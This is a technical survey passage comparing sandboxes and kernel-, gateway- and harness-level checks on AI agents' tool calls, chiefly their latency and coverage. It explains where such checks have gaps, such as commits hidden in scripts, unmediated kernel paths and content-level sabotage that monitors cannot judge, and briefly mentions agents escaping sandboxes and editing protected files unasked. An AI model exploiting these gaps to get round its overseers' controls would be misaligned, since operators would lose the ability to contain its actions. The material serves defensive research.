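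The message test used the supervisor, and the median time rose by 35 microseconds. Both ends ran in a sandbox, so each exchange presumably included two supervised messages, each adding roughly 17 microseconds. Docker was as fast as the bare machine in this test because its established connections stay in the kernel.

Sandlock can also load a program once and then make confined copies of it, which avoids repeating the start-up work. Making 1,000 copies took about 530 milliseconds, or 530 microseconds per copy. Wang and Zheng attribute most of this time to the tracking of new processes that prevents the race. But when they switched off the feature that needs the tracking, the copying rate rose by only about 30%, saving roughly 120 microseconds per copy. The tracking therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the time, unless some of it continued with the feature off.

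A check is generally fast when the kernel can complete it alone. Otherwise, the kernel has to pause the program, wake the supervisor, wait for a response and resume the program. A policy written as a list of directories and ports therefore adds almost no time per operation. A list of permitted hosts is usually more useful for an agent, but network requests then have to go through the supervisor.

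For most tool calls, even that is affordable. A few dozen supervised messages would add less than a millisecond to the median pip call of 4.2 seconds. The cost could become noticeable if a supervisor handles every file access too, as in *AgentBouncer*. At 17 microseconds each, a build that opens 100,000 files would take 1.7 seconds longer. (That is an illustration based on Sandlock's figures, not a measurement of AgentBouncer.)

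Start-up adds more time than either kind of rule. Confining 100 tool calls separately would add about half a second in total with Sandlock. Starting a Docker container for each call would add about 26 seconds in total at the measured rate.

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. The start-up figure is the median of 20 runs and the Redis figures are medians of five, all on one machine. They also tried ten simple operations, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to a host that wasn't on the list, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. This confirms that the rules work as written, but the test didn't include any deliberate attempts to break out of the sandbox.

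Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later. To apply rules to the contents of encrypted web requests, the operator must make the confined program trust a certificate from the sandbox. Without it, Sandlock can restrict which host an encrypted request goes to but not what the request contains.

### Stateful rules inside the kernel

Landlock's rules can't express a policy such as "run the tests before committing", because it depends on what happened earlier. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, enforce this sort of policy with eBPF. (Yusheng Zheng also co-wrote the Sandlock study, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.)

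In one ActPlane example, an agent may run `git commit` only if `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go source file. A harness rule that searches the command string for `git commit` would miss a commit inside a script. ActPlane labels the agent's process, and the kernel copies the label to every process the agent starts. Reading a labelled file or writing to a new one also spreads the label. The kernel records when `go test` finishes successfully and when a source file changes. If a labelled process then runs `git commit` without a recent successful test, ActPlane ends the process.

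ActPlane enforces rules in two ways. *Block* refuses an operation at a security hook before it happens, which leaves no gap for a race. *Kill* ends the process after the operation. This may be enough to stop a program that has just started, but it can't recall data the program has already sent.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues measured how much ActPlane slowed two workloads on a 24-core Intel machine with Linux 6.15. One workload replayed a recorded agent session with 68 tool actions, and the other compiled the Linux kernel. They ran each three times, with and without ActPlane. With 32 rules, the session took 1.9% longer and the compilation 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed within 8.4%. No rule fired in any of these tests, so the figures exclude any overhead from blocked work.

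The paper attributes the session's lower figure to pauses while the agent waits for the model, when ActPlane has little to do. The tools alone must therefore slow down by more than 1.9%. Compilation is the harder test because it constantly starts programs and opens files.

They also timed individual system calls. The table gives medians in microseconds.

| System call | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
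|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process (fork) | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| Start a program (exec) | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to a server | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

These results qualify the rule from Sandlock, because keeping a check inside the kernel keeps the delay small only if the check itself is short. ActPlane makes every decision inside the kernel, but with 32 rules it adds 67 microseconds to a program start, more than Sandlock's supervisor adds to a message and its reply. The comparison is rough because the machines differ. Opening a file takes 23 times as long with 100 rules as without ActPlane, because the kernel has to go through the rules each time.

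Zheng, Wu and colleagues put the time added to a whole tool call at five to six orders of magnitude below a model turn of 2 to 10 seconds, or at most 100 microseconds. That seems too low for many agents. With 32 rules, ActPlane adds about 92 microseconds to creating a process and starting a program in it. If each program start needs a new process, Hong's counts of program starts imply that ActPlane would add 0.3 milliseconds per tool call in CAMEL, 4.7 in SWE-agent and 10.7 in MetaGPT. Over 100 calls, the delay in MetaGPT would be about 1.1 seconds, which is slightly more than the 0.8 seconds Aegis would add as a gateway but still small for a task of several minutes.

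In return, ActPlane covers operations that a harness can't. Zheng, Wu and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had an agent produce five recordings for each, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. Some violations were direct tool calls, and others were hidden inside scripts or behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three alternatives that check only the tool call detected 34–40%. Those three caught almost none of the hidden violations.

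ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless recordings (24%), mostly because a rule was too broad. The alternatives interfered with 24 to 28 of them. The recordings are deliberately close to what the rules forbid, so ordinary work should trigger fewer false positives.

A kernel normally refuses a request with a bare error code such as "operation not permitted", and an agent may not work out what it did wrong. When ActPlane returned only such errors, the agent complied after 31.4% of detected violations. With a short explanation, such as an instruction to run the tests first, it complied after 97.7%. ActPlane also disrupted more harmless recordings with explanations than without them, when it disrupted only one. But an agent that doesn't understand a refusal is likely to use more model turns trying workarounds, and one extra turn takes far more time than thousands of kernel checks.

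Somebody also has to write the rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. A kernel could enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Most of the others concern what a file should contain, and some how the agent should explain itself. An AI agent translated all 607 into ActPlane's language in 34 minutes, for 2.8 cents each. However, the 18 false positives came largely from translated rules like these.

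### Tracing every system call

Tether follows the flow of data more closely. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second should fail.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, where changes don't take effect until the rules have approved them. A tracing tool called strace records the system calls, and a proxy holds back any network request. Tether uses the trace to detect that the second command copied the inventory into the report, so it marks the report as sensitive and blocks the next upload. The mark would carry over through any number of intermediate copies.

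The tracing is probably slow. Strace has to pause the program and hand control to another process to record a system call, so every traced call leaves the kernel. Some harmless runs timed out. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that strace slowed their experiments, but they don't say by how much. They suggest an eBPF tracer as a faster replacement. ActPlane's results indicate that this could work, although those results exclude the time needed to set up a temporary layer and approve its changes.

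The accuracy figures are more complete. Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether stopped all 344 attacks. It also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in the first benchmark and 5.0% in the second, counting whole runs rather than individual calls. In 50 of the 74 false positives, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, which an operator might well want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk. Such a search opens secret files along with everything else, so Tether treats the agent as having seen their contents and restricts what it does next.

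Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which another model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's rules, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%.

The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It covers only runs whose actions Tether can trace and interpret, which leaves out databases and background processes. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules by running them on the benchmarks' recordings, so both the perfect detection rate and the false positive rates may be worse on new tasks. They estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because doing so requires understanding the content, for example when an agent sabotages a file it is allowed to edit.

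System calls don't reveal every transfer of data either. Two programs that share memory can exchange data without a read or write call, and a Linux interface called io_uring lets a program queue file operations without making the usual calls. Tether blocks both, which is safe but may break programs that depend on them.

### Whether every path reaches the check

A check inside the kernel is harder to tamper with, but it still misses any request that doesn't pass through it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes this problem precisely. Son wrote an experimental operating system, Anima OS, whose kernel checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agents run as WebAssembly programs, which can reach the rest of the system only through functions the kernel provides.

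In an earlier version of the study, Son claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through the check. Son withdrew that claim after building a test that lists and examines each path. The test found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the check. Ten of the others only read descriptive data or touched nothing that needs protection. The remaining six, which include calls to store and fetch data and to send messages, could reach protected resources without a check. Complete mediation therefore holds for the tools and the WebAssembly functions, but not yet for the system calls that other programs on Anima OS can make.

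The list is valuable because it shows an operator exactly where the gaps are. Without such a list, a claim of full coverage means little, even from a kernel developer. But Son's test covers only direct calls, and a flaw in the software that runs WebAssembly could open more paths.

Applying the kernel's fixed rules and writing its audit record takes an average of 11.3 microseconds per call, measured over 64 harmless calls. About two-thirds of that time is spent searching the arguments for signs of an attack. The record stays in memory at first, and Son estimates that saving each record permanently would add about a millisecond.

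Anima OS also uses a language model to check whether each call is dangerous. This takes 358 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-7B, about 32,000 times as long as everything else combined. Son measured the 358 milliseconds with ordinary software on the same computer. On Anima OS itself, with a different set of prompts, the check averaged 2.6 seconds. Only one model check can run at a time, so even at the faster speed, all the agents on the machine share about 2.8 calls per second.

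In 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full Governed MCP system caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls, but only 10 without its model. The full system also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. The dangerous calls it missed included a shell command that hid every file in a web server's directory by renaming them. Governed MCP checks the tool's name and arguments, just as a gateway does, so placing it in the kernel protects the check but doesn't reveal what the command will do.

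All of these checks also depend on the kernel, where a single flaw can disable every one of them. The Anima OS kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust, each of which may compile to several instructions, so it is probably larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to test completely. Linux is far larger. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock addresses and recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile users share a computer.

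## Running tool calls in containers, virtual machines and enclaves

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a program that breaks that kernel still has to get past the host's defences. Containers, gVisor, WebAssembly and enclaves isolate tool calls in other ways. They differ mainly in how much the code inside shares with the host, and anything shared is a possible way out. None of them checks whether an action makes sense. If pip's installation code deletes every file in its sandbox, the isolation has still worked as long as the files outside are unaffected.

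### What the isolated code shares

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel provides with their own view of files, networks and other processes. When pip runs in a container, its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a single kernel bug therefore exposes every container on the machine.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, it can do this with a seccomp filter that stops the program at each call, or with the processor's virtualisation features. The Sentry handles most calls itself. To read a file it needs the host's kernel, but it makes its own request and never passes on the program's. An attacker would usually have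 to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel as well.

A *microVM* is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices and a stripped-down kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud, is a widely used program for running microVMs. The guest's own kernel handles pip's system calls, and the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker partly because the host can limit the guest to channels it chooses. The guest still shares the processor, the physical memory and the program that runs the virtual machine.

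A separate kernel also reduces interference between programs on the same machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a test program beside others that kept allocating memory. In an ordinary container and under gVisor, the test program slowed down as more programs were added, because they all competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. In Firecracker, it was slower just after start-up, but the other programs had no effect on it over time.

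*WebAssembly* is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can use only the functions that its host supplies, as on Son's Anima OS. In *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), a model writes a short program that combines several tool calls, and the host supplies a single function, CALL, so every outside effect has to go through it. But a WebAssembly program usually runs inside its host's process, so a flaw in the WebAssembly runtime could expose that process. Existing command-line tools also have to be rebuilt for WebAssembly, so it suits small generated programs better than a coding agent's terminal.

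An *enclave* is an area of memory that the hardware protects even from the host's operating system. Recent processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Arm's version is called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The host still decides when such a *confidential VM* runs, but it can't read or change the contents. The protection doesn't restrict the code inside, so a hostile installer can still do damage, and the host can no longer inspect it. An enclave is therefore more useful for running the checker than for running the agent's tool calls.

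### Where the start-up time goes

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed complete container starts. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers (which puts each container in a light virtual machine) 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. The gVisor figure is approximate, because a table in the same paper gives about 0.45 seconds. Firecracker's developers report a much shorter time, but only for booting the virtual machine. The paper also presents a competing system, Edera, so there was no particular reason to tune Firecracker for the comparison.

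Isolation probably accounts for little of this time. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the kernel's isolation features add minimal delay. Most of the wait comes from fetching and loading software. For example, in *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container that needed three Python libraries took 17.4 seconds to become ready when the machine had no copy of the container image. Downloading and unpacking the libraries took 15.0 of those seconds, while starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1.

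One remedy is a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a running environment's memory with the libraries already loaded. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots under gVisor and found that the time fits a straight line:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in megabytes

A 100-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds to restore. Adding libraries to a snapshot makes it useful for more scripts but slows the restore for every script that uses it. Readie uses past scripts to choose a small set of snapshots. For each new script, it restores the snapshot that should be ready soonest and loads any missing libraries from disk.

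With Readie's 33 snapshots, 1,535 test scripts waited an average of 0.77 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds with one large shared image and 17 seconds when each script installed its own libraries. The advantage shrank on scripts that another agent had written without knowledge of Readie's training data, where the mean wait rose to 1.86 seconds and the 95th percentile rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, so nobody could have prepared the whole environment in advance.

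Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot takes about as long. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured restore times of 425 milliseconds in E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, and 644 milliseconds in CubeSandbox, a similar system. In E2B, 61% of that time was spent waiting for the agent's first response after the machine had resumed.

WebAssembly starts far faster. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026), a call took about 5.5 milliseconds when the runtime had to compile the program first, and 0.26 to 0.40 when it kept a compiled copy. Those times include a fresh instance for every call. (The same paper puts the fresh instance alone at about 0.5 milliseconds, which can't be quite right if the whole call takes less.)

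### Running costs and boundary costs

Once an environment has started, it can slow down the code inside it or the exchange of files, network data and memory with the outside. With gVisor, these two slowdowns overlap because it intercepts every system call. A post by gVisor (2021) about its use at Ant, a Chinese payments company, puts the interception at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a native system call. 100,000 system calls would therefore take only about 0.07 seconds longer, not counting the work that the Sentry then does.

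*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. According to the paper, the file overhead is unimportant because its agents mostly wait for the model. It may matter more for coding agents, which can spend much of their time running test suites and builds.

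gVisor's *Performance Guide* compares interception methods, but its charts are out of date. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked the project's mailing list why his disk tests didn't match the guide. Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old. It predates the seccomp-based interception that gVisor now uses by default, which Koopmans said performs much better.

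Runtime overhead also depends on the program. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) tested a small control program for mobile networks. The program used 65% more processor time in a container than on the bare machine, and 29% more in WebAssembly. Its memory use roughly tripled in both, from only 9.7 megabytes. By contrast, a web server in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) handled 792 requests per second in a confidential container on Arm CCA, 3% fewer than the 820 or so it handled in an ordinary container.

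### A new environment for every call, or one per session

Start-up happens once per environment, while boundary costs recur with every call:

cost per call = start-up time ÷ calls served + boundary cost

The table assumes a boundary cost of 5 milliseconds, about one new connection under gVisor, so that only start-up differs between the rows.

| Environment | Start-up | Cost with one call | Cost per call with 100 calls |
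|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly, not yet compiled (*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*) | 5.5 ms | 10.5 ms | 5.1 ms |
| E2B, restored from a snapshot (Dong and colleagues) | 425 ms | 430 ms | 9.3 ms |
| Docker (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | 570 ms | 575 ms | 10.7 ms |
| gVisor (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | 680 ms | 685 ms | 11.8 ms |
| Firecracker, complete start (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | 2,422 ms | 2,427 ms | 29.2 ms |
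| Container image not yet on the machine (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 17,400 ms | 17,405 ms | 179 ms |

In a session of 100 calls, starting a new gVisor container for each call would add 68.5 seconds, or 14% of the median task time of 8.1 minutes that Zheng and colleagues measured. Using one container for the whole session would add 1.2 seconds. Firecracker would add four minutes with a new virtual machine for each call, or three seconds with one for the whole session. After 136 calls in one gVisor container, the accumulated boundary overhead equals the start-up time, and further reuse saves little.

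An operator can also keep a *warm pool*, a stock of environments that have already started. The agent then waits only for the delay that the isolation boundary adds, but the operator still has to start the environments and keep idle ones in memory. Servers usually have enough memory for this. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container uses about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at peak, so 512 containers took up 5% of the memory on a 2-terabyte server.

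The pool can run dry when many agents make calls at once. Suppose 95% of calls find a Firecracker machine ready and the rest wait 2.4 seconds for a new one. The mean wait is then 0.12 seconds, but the p99 is still 2.4. (The 95% is an illustration.)

### What carries over between calls

An agent can't work unless some state persists between tool calls. After it runs `pip install requests`, the next command should find the library, but a new environment for every call would discard it. The operator can copy the project's files from one environment to the next, but this also copies any changes an attacker has made to them.

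According to Dong and colleagues, a reused environment keeps edited files, installed packages, caches and temporary files on disk, and the interpreter's variables, loaded libraries and open files in memory. Readie lets calls in the same session share global variables. This saves time when an agent has loaded a large dataset, but later calls can read a secret that an earlier one left in a variable, and malicious code can replace a function that later calls rely on. An operator should therefore never pass a used environment to another customer.

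A Python package loaded in a snapshot can change how a script behaves even if the script never imports it, because some packages modify other packages when they are imported. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of snapshots.

DeltaBox can return the environment to an earlier state. After an action, it freezes the current layer of the file system and keeps a copy of the process. To go back, it switches to the old layer and makes a new process from the copy. This is fast because little changes between actions. In the recordings Dong and colleagues examined, an average step altered 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was already waiting for the model. Going back took an average of 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the copy was no longer in memory.

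Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox so that agents could try several solutions and abandon the bad ones, but an operator could also use it to undo a tool call that a check rejects after the call has run. DeltaBox has to restore files and memory together, because otherwise a process can still hold the contents of files that no longer exist. It can't recall a sent email. It presumably also wouldn't remove an attacker who had taken over the guest's kernel, because it restores files and processes inside a microVM that keeps running.

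### Airlock: a separate machine for the checks

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of agents escaping from several kinds of sandbox. Its design assumes that the agent will take over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. It runs the agent in one confidential VM and the checks in another, and gives the agent's VM no network or disk of its own.

When pip opens a connection, a small program in the agent's VM intercepts the call and sends it through shared memory to the second VM. A supervisor there checks the destination against the network policy, opens the connection itself and passes the data along. The second VM also holds the agent's files and checks the requests that reach it. Real passwords and keys never leave it. The agent gets dummy credentials, and the supervisor inserts the real ones into requests to approved services.

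Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, using OpenClaw as the agent and GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. The mean duration of a local tool call rose from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, or 23%. Calls took 20% longer in memory-heavy tasks and 39% longer in network-heavy ones, but their duration did not change in disk-heavy tasks.

The difference probably depends on how often data has to cross between the machines. The agent's kernel keeps recently used file data in its own memory, so many reads and writes don't have to cross. Network data always crosses, and large transfers between the two VMs ran at less than half the speed of transfers within one. Small messages between the VMs were slightly faster than those within one. The worst file result was a median delay 2.5 times as long, for programs that wait for every write to reach the disk.

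According to the formula, reuse can't reduce this delay, because the extra 0.24 seconds recurs with every call and adds up to 24 seconds over 100 calls. Whole tasks took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 without it. The increase was only 7% because the model accounted for most of the time. Runs with Airlock also happened to take slightly more steps.

Several features of the test affect these figures:

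- The baseline already ran in a confidential VM, so the 23% measures the move of the checks into a second one and leaves out the cost of confidential computing itself.
- With Airlock, the agent's VM had two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with three of each without it. This may explain part of the slowdown in memory-heavy tasks.
- No processor with Arm CCA was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues emulated it on a small development board. They expect real hardware to be faster.

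All of these figures exclude Airlock's audit ledger. With the ledger on, a new HTTPS connection has to wait until a record of it reaches Azure Confidential Ledger, a remote service. The service only accepts additions, so an attacker who later takes over the second VM can't erase the connections already on record. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as the database write in Xi's pilot product. Tasks opened an average of 14.6 such connections, mostly to reach the model, and the waits added 3.8 seconds per task. Mean task time rose again, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. File accesses don't wait for the ledger, and recording them took 0.07 seconds per task.

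Airlock's guarantees still depend on the second VM's supervisor and full Linux kernel, which are harder for the agent to reach but too large to test completely. Airlock also can't stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy permits.

### AgenTEE and SideKernel

The same group's earlier system runs the agent, its model and outside applications in separate confidential VMs. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead below 5.15% compared with ordinary processes and below 2.53% compared with ordinary VMs, but it measured queries to a model, not tool calls. The models were small (GPT2-Medium and Llama-3.2-1B) and ran on a similar development board, where a chatbot's median query to GPT2-Medium took 93.5 seconds with ordinary processes and 98.3 with AgenTEE. An extra second spent crossing between VMs would add only about 1% to a query that long. The result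 suggests that confidential VMs don't slow long computations much, but an agent that makes many short tool calls could have a much higher overhead.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) tests what sandboxes let people do but doesn't measure their speed. The software starts a new microVM on a Mac for every session and gives it access to the current folder. It passed 19 of 23 tests of features such as file sharing and network access, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, while three other microVM sandboxes passed 12. Prasakis wrote both the software and the tests, which check whether each feature exists, but not how well it works.

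In an informal survey behind the tests, 26 of 68 respondents who used coding agents were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Only 4 of the 33 current and former users complained that a sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Eight disliked having to set everything up again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. The respondents were mostly engineers, a third of them in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among other users.

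SideKernel removes some of this work by weakening the isolation. It automatically shares the current folder, which saves the user a step but still lets the agent delete everything in that folder. Its `save` command keeps installed packages for later sessions, presumably including malicious ones.

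## In-process and kernel checks compared on one task

Each cost figure so far comes from a different test, so comparing them requires a common task. The median task that Zheng and colleagues timed lasted 8.1 minutes, but they don't report how many tool calls it contained. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides a good substitute, an average of 45.6 calls per session across 28.5 million tool calls from GitHub's cloud agents, nearly all from Copilot. Each session is one run of the agent in a fresh sandbox, so it resembles a benchmark task more closely than the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, which stayed open for hours and averaged 101 calls.

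Other counts vary widely. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52.4 calls per session for Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, successful runs took between 46 calls (Claude 4.6) and 123 (Qwen3), and all but one of the agents made more calls when they failed. The table therefore shows both 46 and 100 calls. ActPlane's range depends on how many programs each call starts, which varies from 3 to 117 in Hong's counts.

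| Check | Added per call | 46 calls | Share of 8.1 min | 100 calls | Share of 8.1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit, in memory | 0.069 ms | 0.003 s | 0.0007% | 0.007 s | 0.001% |
| Aegis gateway | 8.3 ms | 0.4 s | 0.08% | 0.8 s | 0.17% |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops gateway | 12.4 ms | 0.6 s | 0.12% | 1.2 s | 0.26% |
| ActPlane in the kernel, 32 rules, program starts only | 0.3–10.7 ms | 0.01–0.5 s | 0.003–0.10% | 0.03–1.1 s | 0.006–0.22% |
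| New Sandlock sandbox for every call | 5 ms | 0.2 s | 0.05% | 0.5 s | 0.10% |
| New Docker container for every call | 263 ms | 12 s | 2.5% | 26 s | 5.4% |
| Airlock | 240 ms | 11 s | 2.3% | 24 s | 4.9% |

The rule checks take less than 0.3% of the task's time, whether they run in the harness, a gateway or the kernel. A new container for every call and Airlock's second virtual machine take a few per cent. Even these add less time than Codex already spends around its tool calls, which averages 1.11 seconds per call in Zhu and colleagues' data and would come to 51 seconds over 46 calls.

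The table is precise enough to separate milliseconds from seconds, but not to rank rows with similar times. The Sandlock and Docker times come from a modest six-core computer, the ActPlane times from a 24-core machine and the Airlock times from a development board. Definitions of start-up also differ. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker in their comparison of sandboxes, while *Goldilocks Isolation* measured 2.4 seconds for a complete start.

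The baselines cause similar problems. The 8.1 minutes include starting one container, which took 31–48% of the time. Without that start-up, the percentages in the table could nearly double. Airlock's baseline already had a sandbox, and its row in the table covers only the delay to local tool calls. Abdollahi and colleagues also used a broader measure, which includes file accesses, request handling and the agent's own processing. That measure rose by 0.43 seconds per model step, so 0.24 seconds per call probably understates the delay.

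But many calls don't need a container. Shell commands and related calls made up 37.4% of the calls that Richards and colleagues collected. An operator who started a new Docker container only for those calls would start about 17 per session, adding 4.5 seconds instead of 12.

Where a check runs is also a poor guide to how much time it adds. *GatewayBench* (2026) timed whole tool calls through several gateways. Most calls took about 0.6 seconds or less, but calls through Enkrypt took 2.6 to 5.4 seconds because its search function returned long lists of servers and tools each time. *MENTOR* (2026) timed several checks on tool calls in the same 47 test cases. With Llama 3.1, a call took 0.59 seconds without a check, 0.57 seconds with AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, and 30.7 seconds with Progent, which can also change its rules during a task.

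### Why one tool call becomes thousands of kernel events

As with pip, a single `pytest` command leads to many requests to the kernel, because Python opens its own libraries, the project's settings and every test file.

Abdollahi and colleagues recorded 236,000 file requests in a single run of an image-processing task. Their other figures imply an average of roughly 54,000 to 100,000 requests per task, since recording took 0.7 to 1.3 microseconds per request and an average of 0.07 seconds per task. The tasks averaged about ten model steps, so each step led to thousands of file requests. The true number of requests must be higher, because the agent's virtual machine answered many reads from memory.

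A delay per event therefore means little without the number of events. The next table applies several delays to all 236,000 requests. (This is an illustration, since not every request opens a file and nobody would send them all to a gateway.)

| Check on each file request | Time per request | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Airlock's log entry | 0.7 µs | 0.16 s |
| ActPlane, opening a file with 32 rules | 6.3 µs | 1.5 s |
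| Sandlock's supervisor | about 17 µs | 4 s |
| Microsoft's toolkit, in memory | 69 µs | 16 s |
| Aegis gateway | 8.3 ms | 33 min |

Microsoft's toolkit took the least time per tool call, but it would take ten times as long as ActPlane if it had to check every file request. Checks at the level of file requests need to take microseconds. An operator can save more time by checking only some kinds of event, such as program starts, which are much rarer than file accesses.

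The number of events also explains why the 1.9% overhead measured for ActPlane may be an underestimate for some agents. The 68 tool actions that Zheng, Wu and colleagues replayed started only 20 shell processes in total.

### A script written in one call and run in the next

Suppose a project forbids commits until the tests have passed. An agent that hasn't run the tests writes `release.sh`, which contains the line `git commit -am "release"`, and runs the file in its next call. A *tool-layer check* acts on the tool call itself, either in the harness or in a gateway. The table compares what it can observe with what a kernel check can observe.

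| Tool call | Information for a tool-layer check | Information for a kernel check |
|---|---|---|
| Write the script | The file name and the full text | A process opens `release.sh` and writes to it |
| Run the script | The command `bash release.sh` | Bash starts, opens `release.sh` and starts git with the argument `commit` |

A tool-layer check could search the text for `git commit` when the agent writes the file. It would also block documentation that mentions the command and miss a script that assembles the command from pieces. The check could instead store the text and retrieve it when the agent runs the script, but another program may have changed the file in the meantime.

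ActPlane's commit rule applies whenever git starts, so it also covers a commit inside a script. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' recordings, the tool-layer checks did about as well as ActPlane when a tool call broke a rule directly, but did worse mostly on indirect violations, such as a commit inside a script.

Kernel rules can fail too. A rule about the program `git` doesn't match a different program that makes commits, although a rule about the files that program writes could still apply. ActPlane failed to correct 28 of the 114 violations, often because a rule was too narrow. After an AI agent saw the evidence and revised the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28. This shows that the rules could be fixed, but not how well the revised rules would work on new cases.

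### A permitted request whose meaning the kernel can't read

Suppose an agent may email a draft report to the company's auditors but not to anyone else. The call to the mail tool includes the recipient's address, so a gateway can apply the rule with a simple comparison. The kernel handles only a connection to the mail provider and some encrypted data. These look much the same whoever the recipient is, so a kernel check has to let the agent email either anyone or no one.

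*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, makes the same point. At the kernel level, an email or a database query appears only as a series of system calls such as `connect()` and `write()`. According to the specification, a product that works only in the kernel can't meet the requirements for decisions that depend on context. The difficulty comes from how Linux receives requests. Son's experimental kernel avoids it by handling tool calls itself, which lets it read their arguments.

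A kernel check can partly compensate by tracking where data goes. *ContractWarden* (2026) aims to enforce rules that restrict network access after an agent reads a protected file, even if the data first passes through another file. Such a rule could keep the report from leaking, but it would also stop the agent from sending the report to the auditors unless someone added an exception.

Even local rules have to be translated into rules about system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), which also checks system calls with eBPF, notes that the same call can require different permissions depending on its arguments. Linux also has near-duplicate calls such as `open` and `openat`, and a rule that covers only one misses the other.

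The wording of the rules is a bigger obstacle. Zheng, Wu and colleagues examined 1,127 project policies that concern observable actions or file contents. Only 26.4% specified every command and path involved. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. A kernel can enforce many of these policies, but only after a person or a model has filled in the missing details.

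### Which actions the checks cover in practice

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) tests how much of an agent's activity each kind of check covers. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections, background processes and scheduled jobs. It defines eight designs, from no check at all to a check in the kernel, and works out which paths each should cover.

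Each design was tested by replaying the same 15 actions through a real harness without a model. Each run started only after the check had correctly refused a forbidden test action. During the run, Tracee, a separate kernel sensor, recorded what actually happened. An action counted as *checked* if the check made a decision about it, *bypassed* if it took effect without a decision, and *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

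Seven of the actions were tool calls to local or remote servers. The other eight took effect directly, by writing files, starting programs, opening connections or reading credentials.

| Location of the check | Paths it should cover, out of 15 | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Checked only the HTTP tool calls |
| Gateway for all tool servers, plus a network block | 3 | Checked all 7 tool calls; the block stopped 2 direct actions |
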